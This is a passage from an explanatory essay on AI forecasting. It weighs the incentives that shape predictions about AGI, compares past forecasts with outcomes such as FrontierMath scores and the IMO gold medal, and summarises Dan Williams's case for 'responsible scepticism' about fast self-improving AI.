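People who give dates often have something to gain from them. A company raising money benefits if investors think AGI is near. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) acknowledged that AI companies praising their technology can look like propagandists, and wrote that spending too much time "talking your book" is bad for the soul. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, described telling an audience at the International Monetary Fund that the early stages of the singularity had begun. He was open about both narrating AI progress and helping to cause it.

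Groups that warn about AI attract more attention and funding if the danger is close. Academics who have spent their careers on other methods have reason to hope that language models will reach a limit, and critics who have called AI overhyped for years would be embarrassed to change their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their own field, and that even experts have no track record of predicting AGI, since it has never arrived.

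A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a forecast wrong. It is more useful to check how people's shorter-term predictions turned out.

### How past forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. So did Todd, who predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054, which was 28 years too late.

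Company leaders mostly erred the other way. Todd suggests that events they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. If a similar delay applied to Hassabis's two to three years, AGI could take up to nine years, though a rule based on short forecasts may not work for longer ones. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five prominent predictions had come true by September. Elon Musk, for example, had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site collects the loudest predictions, so its sample is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

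Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have little visible effect on employment or economic growth by now, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well. Forecasters have recently been better at predicting how slowly the economy would respond than how quickly AI would improve.

The same pattern may affect forecasts of AI research. In METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, the median expert gave a 20% chance that progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. By October 2026, METR thought Anthropic was already progressing about twice as fast. The threefold speed-up hasn't happened yet, but 8% now looks low.

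### Responsible scepticism

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, asks what a reasonable sceptic should still doubt given this record. He examines the view that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. A responsible sceptic, in his sense, accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever human minds do, but doubts these three predictions. He counts Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker among these sceptics.

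One reason to doubt the claims is that they predict the largest and fastest change in human history within a few years, and most predictions of that kind have been wrong. But a low starting probability should rise when surprising predictions come true. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did.

Dan Williams broadly sympathises with the sceptics, but he finds none of their arguments decisive. He thinks their best arguments suggest that AI will improve itself more slowly, that superintelligence will be weaker and more uneven, and that society will take longer to change, but not that AI is developing in a different direction.

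That is a fair description of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption, but forecasters disagree mostly about speed and scale. AI could keep improving in the predicted direction without ever becoming an ASI, if it never outperforms large groups of experts in fields with little data. A government that expects superintelligence in 2027 has to make very different decisions from one that expects it in 2057, even if both are right about the direction.
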